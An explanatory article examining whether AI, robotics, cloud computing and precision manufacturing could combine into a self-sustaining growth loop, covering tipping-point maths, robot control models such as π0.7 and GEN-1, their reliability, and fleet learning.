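# How AI, robotics, cloud computing and precision manufacturing could combine to cause rapid technological change

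## The four technologies and what a tipping point is

Artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, cloud computing and precision manufacturing developed as separate industries, but each now relies on the other three. AI supplies control, robots supply physical action, cloud computing supplies shared computing power and data, and precision manufacturing supplies accurate parts. Some researchers think the combination could greatly speed up technological change, because machines that help design and build more machines could drive their own growth. Others expect the slowest steps, such as building factories or testing products, to limit the pace. Much of the disagreement is about whether that growth could ever sustain itself, and what that would require.

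### The four technologies

Developers train an **AI model** by having a computer adjust millions or billions of numbers inside a mathematical function until the outputs match examples or earn a high score. The inputs and outputs can be text, images or sound. In a robot, the inputs can be camera pictures and the outputs motor commands. An AI agent is a model that repeatedly takes a step, such as running a program or placing an order, reads the result and picks the next step. A model outputs only signals, so moving anything requires another device.

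The usual definition of a **robot**, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), is a programmed mechanism, with actuators and a degree of autonomy, that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means doing the intended task based on the robot's current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in. ISO therefore classes an arm that someone steers from a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. A robot's sensors measure its surroundings and its own joints. Its controller, made up of hardware and software, works out what to do. Its actuators, such as motorised joints, use electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic power to turn the control signal into motion. When a robot picks up a cup, for example, the camera locates it, the controller calculates the joint angles, and the motors turn the joints. Sensors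 in the joints measure how far they actually moved, so that the controller can correct the error.

**Cloud computing** means renting computing power, storage or software over a network instead of owning the machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists five features: self-service without going through the provider's staff, access over a network from ordinary devices, machines pooled among many customers, capacity that grows and shrinks quickly with demand, and metered use. A company that needs a thousand processors for one afternoon can pay for just that afternoon. A cloud can also be private, serving the units of a single organisation. For robots, pooling matters as much as renting, because robots in different cities can add to a shared store of data and load the same software from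 it.

**Precision manufacturing** means making parts to a stated tolerance, which is the most a part can differ from its intended size and still work. Suppose a drawing calls for a shaft 20 millimetres across and a hole of 20.03 millimetres, each with a tolerance of 0.01 millimetres either way, about a seventh of the width of a hair. The widest acceptable shaft is then 20.01 millimetres and the narrowest acceptable hole is 20.02, so any acceptable shaft fits any acceptable hole. Nobody has to file the parts to fit, and the shafts and the parts they fit into can come from factories that have never dealt with each other. Chipmakers work to much finer tolerances, measured in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

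### What convergence means

Two technologies converge when the output of one becomes an input to the other. Four technologies allow twelve such links, counting each direction separately. Writers on technology use "convergence" more loosely, often to mean several things improving at once, but the narrower meaning is more useful.

| From | To AI | To robots | To cloud computing | To precision manufacturing |
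|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | – | Control: images and instructions in, movements out | Help with chip design, software and the running of data centres | Cutting programs and inspection of finished parts |
| **Robots** | Records of physical work to train on | – | Labour to assemble and service equipment | Labour to load machines and move parts |
| **Cloud computing** | Processors for training and running models | Computing too heavy to carry on board, and data shared between robots | – | Simulation, and data pooled from many machines |
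| **Precision manufacturing** | The chips that models run on | Gears, bearings, motors and sensors | Servers, storage drives and cooling parts | – |

The links between the technologies differ a lot in strength. Precision parts are nearly essential for a robot arm, because an error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder moves the hand of a one-metre arm by 1.7 millimetres, enough to miss a small screw hole. Robot labour in data centres is useful but not essential, since people can do the same work.

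Technologies can also be linked to little effect, because a company can collect a machine's data without acting on it. At a 2016 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), Humera Malik of the analytics company Dat-uh said that large North American manufacturers had spent almost $7 trillion fitting old equipment with sensors, and that the investment helped them use only about 1% of their operating data in business decisions. Malik's company sold software for using the rest, so the figure is best read as a sales argument about a real problem.

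Links matter most when they form a feedback loop, in which more of a thing leads to the production of still more of it. Better chips improve AI models, better models improve the machining of chipmaking equipment, and better equipment improves chips. But a loop may amplify an outside improvement only slightly before the effect dies out. If each of those three links passes on half of the improvement it receives, a 1% gain in chips returns as a gain of an eighth of 1%, then a sixty-fourth, and so on, for a total gain of about 1.14%. For improvement to continue without outside help, a full circuit has to return at least as much as went in. One weak link can prevent that. If two links pass on 150% of what they receive and the third passes on 40%, the circuit returns 90%.

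### The threshold

A tipping point is a threshold past which a process keeps itself going without the outside push that started it. Climate researchers have studied the idea most closely. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on thresholds in nature and society, defines a tipping point as occurring when change in part of a system "becomes self-perpetuating ...". It adds that the change is frequently abrupt and often irreversible, but its definition requires neither. The report calls the small change that moves a system past the threshold a trigger. For technology, it helps to use a stricter definition and count only specific, measurable developments as triggers.

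A stock of machines that make machines shows how the threshold works. Start with 100 machines. Each year every machine yields *r* new ones on average (a fraction, so that *r* = 0.12 means 12 new machines for each 100), and 10% of the stock wears out. Next year's stock is this year's multiplied by 1 + *r* − 0.10, and after *t* years the stock is

100 × (0.90 + *r*)^*t*.

If *r* is below 0.10, the machines wear out faster than they replace themselves, and the stock shrinks towards zero. Above 0.10, the stock grows for as long as materials, energy and space last. The table shows one stock on each side of this threshold, and a third stock, also below it, whose owners buy five machines a year from outside.

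| Year | *r* = 0.08 | *r* = 0.12 | *r* = 0.08, plus 5 bought each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 98 | 102 | 103 |
| 3 | 94 | 106 | 109 |
| 10 | 82 | 122 | 127 |
| 20 | 67 | 149 | 150 |
| 30 | 55 | 181 | 168 |

If *r* is 0.08, the stock falls to about 55% of its starting size in 30 years, while at 0.12 it grows to about 181%. After one year, however, the two stocks are at 98% and 102%, and an observer whose count could be off by 3% might not be able to tell them apart. The change is also gradual when *r* crosses the threshold. If *r* rose from 0.08 to 0.12 over a decade, the stock would shrink more and more slowly, level off, and then begin to grow by up to 2% a year, which would double it in 35 years.

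The trigger in this example would be anything that raises *r* above 0.10, such as a robot that takes over an assembly step the machines could not do before. A longer working life would have the same effect. If wear fell from 10% a year to 7%, a stock with *r* = 0.08 would start to grow without any improvement in production. With wear still at 10%, the stock would start to shrink again if *r* fell back to 0.08.

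### Fast growth, adoption curves and sudden jumps

The stock with bought-in machines is the largest of the three for the first two decades, although it never crosses the threshold. Its growth comes from the purchases. If they continue, the stock levels off at 250, where the yearly loss of 2% equals the five new machines, and if they stop, it shrinks. Exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by a steady percentage, can also depend on outside support. An industry may double its output every year because investors keep adding money and employers keep adding workers. Its growth rate doesn't show whether it would keep growing without them, while even a process growing at 2% a year may sustain itself.

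It can be hard to tell in practice whether a market has tipped, as electric cars in Norway show. In *Positive Tipping Points*, Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025) date the tipping of the Norwegian car market to around 2012. They say tipping happens when reinforcing feedbacks, such as costs that fall as more units are made, overcome the balancing feedbacks that hold the old state in place. (In the machine example, production is the reinforcing feedback and wear is the balancing one.) But they also list purchase subsidies, access to carpool lanes and better batteries from the world market among the conditions that made the change possible. Rising sales alone don't show that a market has tipped, because heavy subsidies can also raise sales. A better test is whether sales hold up after the subsidies end.

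An S-shaped adoption curve is even easier to mistake for a tipping point. The share of people who use a new product often climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users run out. Tipping can produce that shape, and Alkemade and colleagues describe change that accelerates and then slows as a new state settles in. A process with no threshold can also produce it. In the standard logistic curve, growth depends on the number of users multiplied by the number of people who have yet to adopt, and any starting number above zero leads to full adoption. A government mandate that phases in a product could also produce an S-curve.

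The logistic curve is steepest at 50% adoption, which is above the tipping threshold in the studies of social networks that Alkemade and colleagues cite. Those studies put the threshold between 10% and 43% of a population, most commonly near 25%. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, used the term in another way. In his book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), which draws on a 2015 survey by the Forum, a tipping point is the moment when a technology reaches mainstream society. That is a level of use, and a product can reach it with or without a self-sustaining process.

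A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of technology that would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. If a new gearbox cut the price of a robot as much in one year as it had fallen in the previous ten, that would be a discontinuity of ten years. The price might then return to its earlier slow decline without the technology passing a tipping point. The stock with *r* = 0.12 is past its tipping point but shows no jump in any year. A discontinuity and a tipping point can coincide if the cheaper robot lifts *r* over the threshold, but someone watching only for jumps would miss a slow crossing.

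### Where the talk of convergence came from

The present vocabulary began as German industrial policy. Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig (2013) write in *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* that an alliance of industry and research figures launched the programme in January 2011 and that the federal government adopted it that November. The "4.0" refers to a fourth industrial revolution, following three that they attribute to mechanisation, electricity and information technology. They expected the fourth to come from networks of machines, warehouses and production lines that exchange information and control one another. Much of the promised benefit was flexibility, such as making a single custom item at a profit or using cloud computers to simulate alternative suppliers within moments of losing one. They wanted to keep German manufacturing competitive, and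 they expected "an evolutionary process" that would move at different rates in different companies.

Schwab widened the idea in 2016 by describing a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a fusion of technologies across the physical, digital and biological domains. This was the theme of both his book and that year's Davos meeting, according to the World Economic Forum's release *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016). In the book, Schwab comes close to claiming a feedback loop when he argues that change has become exponential because "new technology begets newer and ever more capable technology", but he gives no rate or threshold. He also reports that US labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year between 2007 and 2014, half the rate of 2000 to 2007, which fits poorly with exponential change. He explained that statistics miss many of the gains from free digital services and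 that the larger gains had yet to arrive.

At a workshop recorded by the National Academies, Al Wavering of NIST said that manufacturing technologies such as 3D printing, automation, digital models and new materials were becoming viable and converging. He asked how to make sure that the different components would work together.

The later idea of an industrial explosion is a much stronger claim than Industry 4.0. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, which build more in turn. Industry 4.0 aims for better output from a given plant, so it could succeed completely while people still built and maintained every machine. An industrial explosion requires factories to build new factories and machines faster than the old ones wear out, with little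 or no human labour. In the example, *r* has to exceed the rate of wear with no outside purchases, and then keep rising as the technology improves.

Forethought thinks it more plausible that an array of factories would make the parts for one another's machines than that a single robot would copy itself. It expects the process to begin with AI directing human workers, because people can already do the physical jobs that robots cannot, but it describes its note as rough and has limited confidence in the conclusions. Moving to the next stage depends on robots that can do a factory's manual work without a person standing by.

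## How AI controls robots, and how reliably

Most factory robots already work without a person standing by, but only because engineers have arranged everything around them. To set up a conventional arm, a technician stores a list of positions, each a set of joint angles, and the controller moves the arm through the list repeatedly. A fixture holds every part in the same place, because the gripper would miss a bracket that was two centimetres too far to the left. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have had more precision and force than a human arm for over half a century, but that engineers had to program every motion in advance, at massive cost. That cost is worthwhile for a weld that a car factory repeats a million times, but rarely when the objects vary, as in a bin of loose parts or a basket of laundry.

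A vision-language-action model calculates a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction, rather than using stored positions. If a bracket lies two centimetres to the left of its usual place, the images differ, so the model calculates different movements. The drawback is that a model can get a movement wrong, especially in a situation unlike its training examples, whereas a programmed arm does the same thing every time.

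### From camera image to movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American company Physical Intelligence, describes one such model in detail. The same model controls several kinds of robot arm, each with a simple gripper that has two parallel fingers.

The model receives up to four camera views: one from the front, one from each wrist and sometimes one from the rear. It also receives a few earlier frames, the current angles of the robot's joints, and text that names the task ("peel vegetables") and the next small step ("pick up the peeler"). A separate network can break a long task into these steps. Another can supply a picture of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, which specifies details that the text omits, such as how to grip a fridge handle.

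A network with about four billion adjustable numbers processes all of this. Physical Intelligence built it from Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text, so the network could link the word "peeler" to the look of a peeler before it trained on any robot data. A smaller network, with 860 million adjustable numbers, then produces a batch of 50 future commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so one batch covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 before a new batch replaces the rest, so it uses new images to correct its motion two or three times a second.

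The smaller network produces each batch by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. Both methods start from random numbers and turn them, in small steps, into something that resembles the training examples. In a common form of flow matching, the computer mixes a recorded batch of movements *A* with random noise *N* during training:

*x* = (1 − *s*) × *N* + *s* × *A*,

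where *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives *x*, *s* and the scene, and learns to predict *A* − *N*, the direction from the noise to the movement. On a working robot there is no recorded *A*. The network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions, which in π0.7 takes five steps. If a joint should turn to 30 degrees and the random start is −10, the direction is +40, and each of the five steps adds 8.

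The random noise keeps the network from averaging the different motions in its training data. If half the people in the data reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, a network that predicted the average would drive the gripper into the cup. With flow matching, the gripper goes around one side or the other, depending on the random starting point.

The last stage usually involves no learning. A fast controller compares the commanded angle of each joint with the measured one and sets the motor's turning force to

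force = *a* × (commanded angle − measured angle) − *b* × (speed of the joint).

The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot.

π0.7 takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to compute a batch of movements on one data-centre processor, and the arm keeps following the previous batch in the meantime. Its developers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that each new batch would join smoothly onto the previous one.

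Google DeepMind splits the work similarly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and checks their progress, and another that turns each step into motor commands.

### Where the training data come from

Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written. No comparable collection of recorded robot movements existed, so robotics companies have had to create data or find substitutes.

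The most direct way to collect training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the images and the joint commands. The recordings therefore include the commands the model has to learn to produce. But each hour of data takes an hour of a skilled operator's time and an hour on a robot. The recorded movements also tend to be slow. *GEN-1*, the robotics company Generalist's announcement of its April 2026 model, attributes this to delays, poor visibility and the lack of force feedback, without which operators cannot feel what the gripper touches.

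A robot can fail thousands of times in simulation without breaking anything. To develop Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind had its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon generate thousands of simulated trials from a single filmed scene, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). But simulators only approximate friction, cloth and soft materials, so a grip that works on a simulated shirt may slip on a real one. DeepMind combined the simulated trials with real demonstrations.

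Video of people covers far more kinds of work than any laboratory could stage. But it doesn't show the forces involved or the joint commands a robot would need, and a human hand moves differently from a gripper. The company Generalist gives people cheap wearable devices that record their activities, and has collected over half a million hours of this data without using robots. It then needs about one hour of robot data for each task, which has to teach the model both the task and the robot's body.

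A robot can also learn by practising, through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task and receives a score, and the computer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Practice can make a robot better at a task than the demonstrations it learned from. GEN-1, for example, can work faster than its demonstrations, and Generalist credits practice with part of its speed. But practice on real hardware happens in real time, something has to score every attempt, and a robot that never succeeds has little to learn from.

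Practice also tends to produce specialist models. Physical Intelligence had trained separate versions of an earlier model to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. Ai and colleagues added recordings from those specialists to the training data of a general model, π0.7, which matched them on all three jobs. It completed more items per hour than the specialists on boxes and the harder laundry task.

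How much more data helps depends on how it is labelled and how varied it is. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Without labels, adding the lower-ranked recordings could make the model worse. When each recording was labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept rising as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. The labels let the model tell good examples from bad, and in use the operator asks for top quality and no mistakes. Removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

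Generalist makes a stronger claim in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which presents scaling laws for robots, meaning that performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, as it did for language models. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 fits that claim but can't confirm it or show how much another hour of data would help, because the company changed the data, computing power, algorithms and practice methods together.

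### What robots could do in 2026

The gains on familiar tasks have been large. Generalist compared GEN-1 with GEN-0, which was five months older, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no general training before it learned the task.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

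Generalist's GEN-1 model folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. Generalist filmed long runs without human intervention, including 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes and 1,800 blocks. A robot with a 99% chance of completing each item would complete 200 in a row about 13% of the time and 1,800 almost never, so GEN-1's success rate at packing blocks must be far above 99%. The robot may have fumbled during these runs and recovered by itself. Generalist says other tasks it tried fall short of 99%, and some would need higher success rates or speeds to be useful.

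Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's newest model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order that each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette, the success rate was 30% to 100% higher than with earlier versions, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a 50% rise could take a task's success rate from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

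Ai and colleagues compared the model π0.7 with people at folding a T-shirt using a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model's training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. The people were ten of the team's most experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, and each had three attempts without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. Operators of the smaller robots in the training data had approached the cloth at a tilt, but π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

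With only 30 human attempts, the true human rate could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower. More importantly, the people were operating a robot. Almost any adult can fold a T-shirt quickly by hand, so the experiment shows that the model can match a skilled robot operator, which is a lower standard than matching a worker folding by hand.

Robots succeed less often on unfamiliar tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, but 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press and scoop rice into a cooker without any robot data for those tasks. It also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. A long new task, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, was too complex to carry out from a single command. A person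 had to guide the robot through it aloud, step by step. The developers could then train a planning network on those spoken steps to replace the person.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the results. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*, one of the researchers describes an early air-fryer trial in which half an hour of rewording raised the success rate from 5% to 95%.

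It is also hard to tell how new a task is to a model. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large that it may contain related skills, and that similar kitchen appliances appeared in some of the human video and outside data. They did find one clean test of whether the model followed instructions or repeated patterns from its training data, which showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse. Earlier models struggled when asked to move food from the microwave to the fridge, and π0.7 needed generated pictures of the goal to do it well.

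Scores on public benchmarks, which anyone can run, are lower, though they are for older models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025, scores 20.5% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, and a version compressed by Multiverse Computing scores 30.8%.

Work for paying customers is a different test of reliability. A laundry robot running π0.6, the model between π0.5 and π0.7, worked by itself 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's, and the same model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). One customer quoted by Physical Intelligence saw success rates improve with each generation of the model, but still employed a team to step in remotely. In October 2026, Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue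 yet* quoted the company as saying that real-world applications "are not easy".

### Why the last few per cent matter

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and each step adds to the chance of failure. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
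| 96% | 66% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A robot that gets 99% of steps right will fail at about four out of ten 50-step jobs. To finish 99% of those jobs, it would have to get 99.98% of the steps right.

The formula assumes that every failed step ruins the job, but a robot can sometimes try again. Suppose each step works 99% of the time, and the robot notices nine out of ten failures and retries those steps once. This cuts the failure rate per step about tenfold, to 0.1%, and raises the success rate of a 50-step job from 60% to 95%. Recovering from mistakes is also one of GEN-1's more useful skills. When a washer slipped in its grip, the robot could set the part down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to turn it, or use its other hand. Retrying doesn't help when the failure can't be undone, such as when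 a robot drops a glass and it breaks.

Error rates also determine how many people a group of robots needs. At the warehouse pace of 165 items an hour, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time makes an error about every nine minutes. At 99% it makes one about every 36 minutes, and at 99.9% about every six hours. If each error takes a person one minute to fix, and errors never coincide, one person could look after nine robots at 96%, 36 at 99% and over 360 at 99.9%. A company could therefore save money with robots that succeed 96% of the time, but still need people on every shift.

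Getting from 96% to 99.9% means removing 39 of every 40 errors, and those that remain tend to be unusual. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects closing the gap at Mercedes-Benz to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, the laboratory's head of robotics, adds that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of task. An industrial robot maker can choose accuracy, but machines meant to run whole factories need both.

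### The dispute over data and dexterity

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but a robot that can fold a shirt is still newsworthy. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in the 1980s, and it became known as Moravec's paradox. It is relatively easy to make computers match adults at tests of reasoning, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but far less time to refine abstract thought. The pattern also appears within physical skills. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee notes that robots can dance well but struggle to pick something up without crushing it.

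A simpler explanation is that robots have had too little data to learn from. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robotics faces a data gap of 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. (Reading 240 words a minute without a break, a person would get through about 13 trillion words in that time.) He advised using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, then letting them gather data as they work.

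Generalist's half a million hours equal 57 years of continuous recording. Goldberg's yardstick is about 1,750 times larger, a gap of nearly eleven doublings. But an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling objects, and the 2026 results suggest that robots can learn a lot from much less data. GEN-1 reached 99% on several tasks with an hour of robot data for each, and Parada says that the version of Gemini Robotics 2 that runs on the robot itself typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body. Wearable recorders also make the gap cheaper to close, and pooling data from robots already at work may do the same.

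These results don't show that a robot can skip the hour of training. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets outside developers upload data and adapt the company's models to each application. The data gap is now small for a single chosen task, but the 60% to 80% success rate suggests that it is still considerable for tasks nobody has prepared.

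Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks that more of the same data won't be enough. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, summarises his view that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which engineers lack the sensors to record. If he is right, a model trained on a million hours of video could still lack the information people use to judge how firmly to hold an egg. Collier also gives the usual reply, that robots can use other sensors instead, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to compensate for cameras that are worse than the human eye.

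Binder doubts that touch is essential. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better than that. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. On this view, machines are already physically capable of skilled work but lack competent control. Cotra likewise leans towards thinking that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do.

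The π0.7 results support Binder up to a point. With two-fingered grippers, the model makes espresso, peels vegetables, cuts zucchini and turns shirts inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence had to adapt a model to some tasks of this kind for a "Robot Olympics". Four months later, π0.7 came close to matching the specialised models without that step, using hardware that had been capable of these jobs all along.

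The shirt-folding experiment is less favourable to Binder. People controlled simple grippers, which is close to the arrangement he has in mind, and even experienced people failed about one attempt in five. These were their first attempts with those arms, so they might have improved quickly with practice. But general intelligence didn't immediately make a gripper perform as well as a hand. The prosthesis example is also limited, because the wearer of a cable-driven hook feels the cable's tension through the harness and often has a natural hand to help.

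Brooks's argument is hardest to test on the tasks that laboratories usually show. A camera can follow most of a box-folding job, but someone connecting a plug behind a panel works largely by feel. DeepMind seems to consider touch useful, since it trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 5,000 hours of handling data that included touch, shared across several robots, Infobae reports. That counts against the ideas that nobody can collect such data and that cameras are enough. The evidence so far favours simple hands for a wide range of factory and household work, but assembly by feel remains an open question.

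### The trigger: unfamiliar manual work

The trigger for this link would be a robot that matches human reliability and speed on manual tasks it has not trained for. Unfamiliar tasks matter because a factory contains thousands of small jobs, which change whenever the product does. As long as people must collect data and adapt a model for each job, human labour limits how fast robots spread. A robot that could take over new jobs from a short explanation would remove that limit and could raise the number of machines that existing machines produce.

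In a fair test, an outside group would pick tasks from real workplaces after the model's training had ended. The robot and a person new to the job would get the same instructions, and the person would use their own hands. The testers would then compare success rates and times. They would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

As of December 2026, the closest available measure is π0.7's 60% to 80% success rate on unfamiliar tasks. To fail only 1% of the time, it would have to fail 20 to 40 times less often. Generalist cut its average failure rate by about that much, from 36% with GEN-0 to 1% with GEN-1, but on tasks for which it had robot data. Lee warns against extrapolating from such gains, citing self-driving cars. He says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict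 how long reaching 99.99% would take.

Robots' speed is harder to compare with people's, because laboratories mostly compare their robots with earlier robots. Box folding has become almost three times faster, but Parada wrote in July 2026 that DeepMind's robots still needed to move faster and that the company was still working towards human-level dexterity.

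## What cloud computing adds to robots

A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has mostly rare errors left to fix, and it encounters each one too seldom to learn much from it. Suppose a packing robot fails on one kind of crumpled package, which appears once in 100,000 items. At 165 items an hour and 16 hours a day, one robot would encounter such a package about every 38 days, while a thousand robots would together encounter about 26 a day. If the robots uploaded their recordings to a shared store, developers would soon have enough examples to work on the problem.

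James Kuffner, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who was then working at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010 for robots that use remote computers and data. *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (Kuffner, 2010) proposed moving heavy computing off the robot, which would make it cheaper and lighter and extend its battery life. The paper also proposed a shared library of skills, built partly by mining the history of every connected robot. Networks had only recently become fast enough for this. By Kuffner's figures, mobile broadband speeds had risen from 64 kilobits to 150 megabits a second in ten years.

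Robots that pool what they learn send a lot of data over the network, but the data can arrive hours late. A robot controlled by a remote computer sends much less data but needs every reply within a fraction of a second.

### Fleet learning

In fleet learning, each robot records its camera images, joint positions and commands. A person or a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure and selects the recordings to train on. A data centre retrains the robots' shared model on these recordings and sends the new version to every robot. The next round of training uses recordings of the new version's failures.

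A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record 16,000 hours of data daily. The largest open collection of robot demonstrations holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more*, so the fleet would exceed it within four hours. It would match Generalist's half a million hours in about a month. The fleet would need 150 years to close Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years, but a million robots could close it in 55 days. These totals overstate the value of the data if all the robots do the same job, since a model learns more from varied recordings.

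*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the loop with 96 two-armed robots of the same model. The robots practised putting a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box and closing it, which takes two to three minutes. People had already trained the control model with demonstrations and corrections. During the practice, operators only reset the table and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The success rate rose from 79.2% before the practice to 98.3% afterwards. Both figures come from 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement carried over to machines that had not practised. People steering the robots by hand succeeded 75% of the time.

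The robots learned by copying only successful attempts, but the failures determined which parts they copied most. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of its recording from just before the end of the attempt. It then searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and typically kept the ten best matches. Training used those moments more often. A robot that fumbled the charger could therefore learn from others that had held a charger in nearly the same position. In a trial with 16 robots, this method reached 86.7%, against 64.2% when training drew on all the successes equally.

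Larger fleets generally produced better results. With only eight robots, practice made the model worse than it was at the start, possibly because they recorded too few kinds of success. Each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether 96 robots learn more than 16 robots practising six times as long, although the 96 would finish sooner.

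Adding robots speeds up learning more in some systems than in others. *SOP* (2026), which describes an earlier system of this type, found that going from one robot to four sped up learning almost in proportion. In an Nvidia project covered by The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, going from one station to eight cut the time to master one task from about five hours to two, which is only about two and a half times as fast.

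Yu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, but pooling can also improve one model at many tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Learning while Deploying*, using 16 robots and eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. Their model reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice, with people sometimes stepping in to correct the robots.

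This still takes human labour. When the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, operators had to judge the results and reset the tables. The Nvidia project automated much of that work by having AI coding agents set up automatic resets and write programs that recognised success, using a few minutes of example video. At a customer's site, robots may not need a separate reset because work on the next order can reset the scene.

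Getting the first robots into paid work is harder. Deepak Pathak, the head of the robotics company Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Understanding AI: robots have to be useful before customers will deploy them, but they probably need a lot of data to become useful. The 96 robots were used for training, not paid work. A customer of Physical Intelligence did see gains in paid work with each new model, but its account doesn't separate the effect of pooled experience from other improvements.

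### Computing at a distance

A robot that makes 50 movements a second has 20 milliseconds for each. If it had to request every movement from a remote computer, and each reply took 100 milliseconds, it would miss five movements while waiting for each one. Sending movements in one-second batches, as π0.7 does, avoids a wait before every movement.

Each new batch of movements has to join smoothly with the last. After a 100-millisecond delay, the first five movements of a new batch are out of date, and jumping to the sixth could jerk the arm. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) describes a method that sets those first movements to match the ones the robot is about to make, then fills in the rest to follow on from them. On a mobile robot, the normal delay was 139 milliseconds, and the network caused 21 of them. With this method, adding another 200 milliseconds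 did not reduce the work the robot completed per minute, whereas a robot that paused between batches slowed down badly.

A remote computer can even respond sooner than one on board. The table gives estimates for π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, taken from *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026). The on-board computer is Nvidia's Jetson Thor, and the others use a much faster data-centre processor.

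| Where the model runs | Delay | Movements out of date |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 53 ms | 2 |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 0 |
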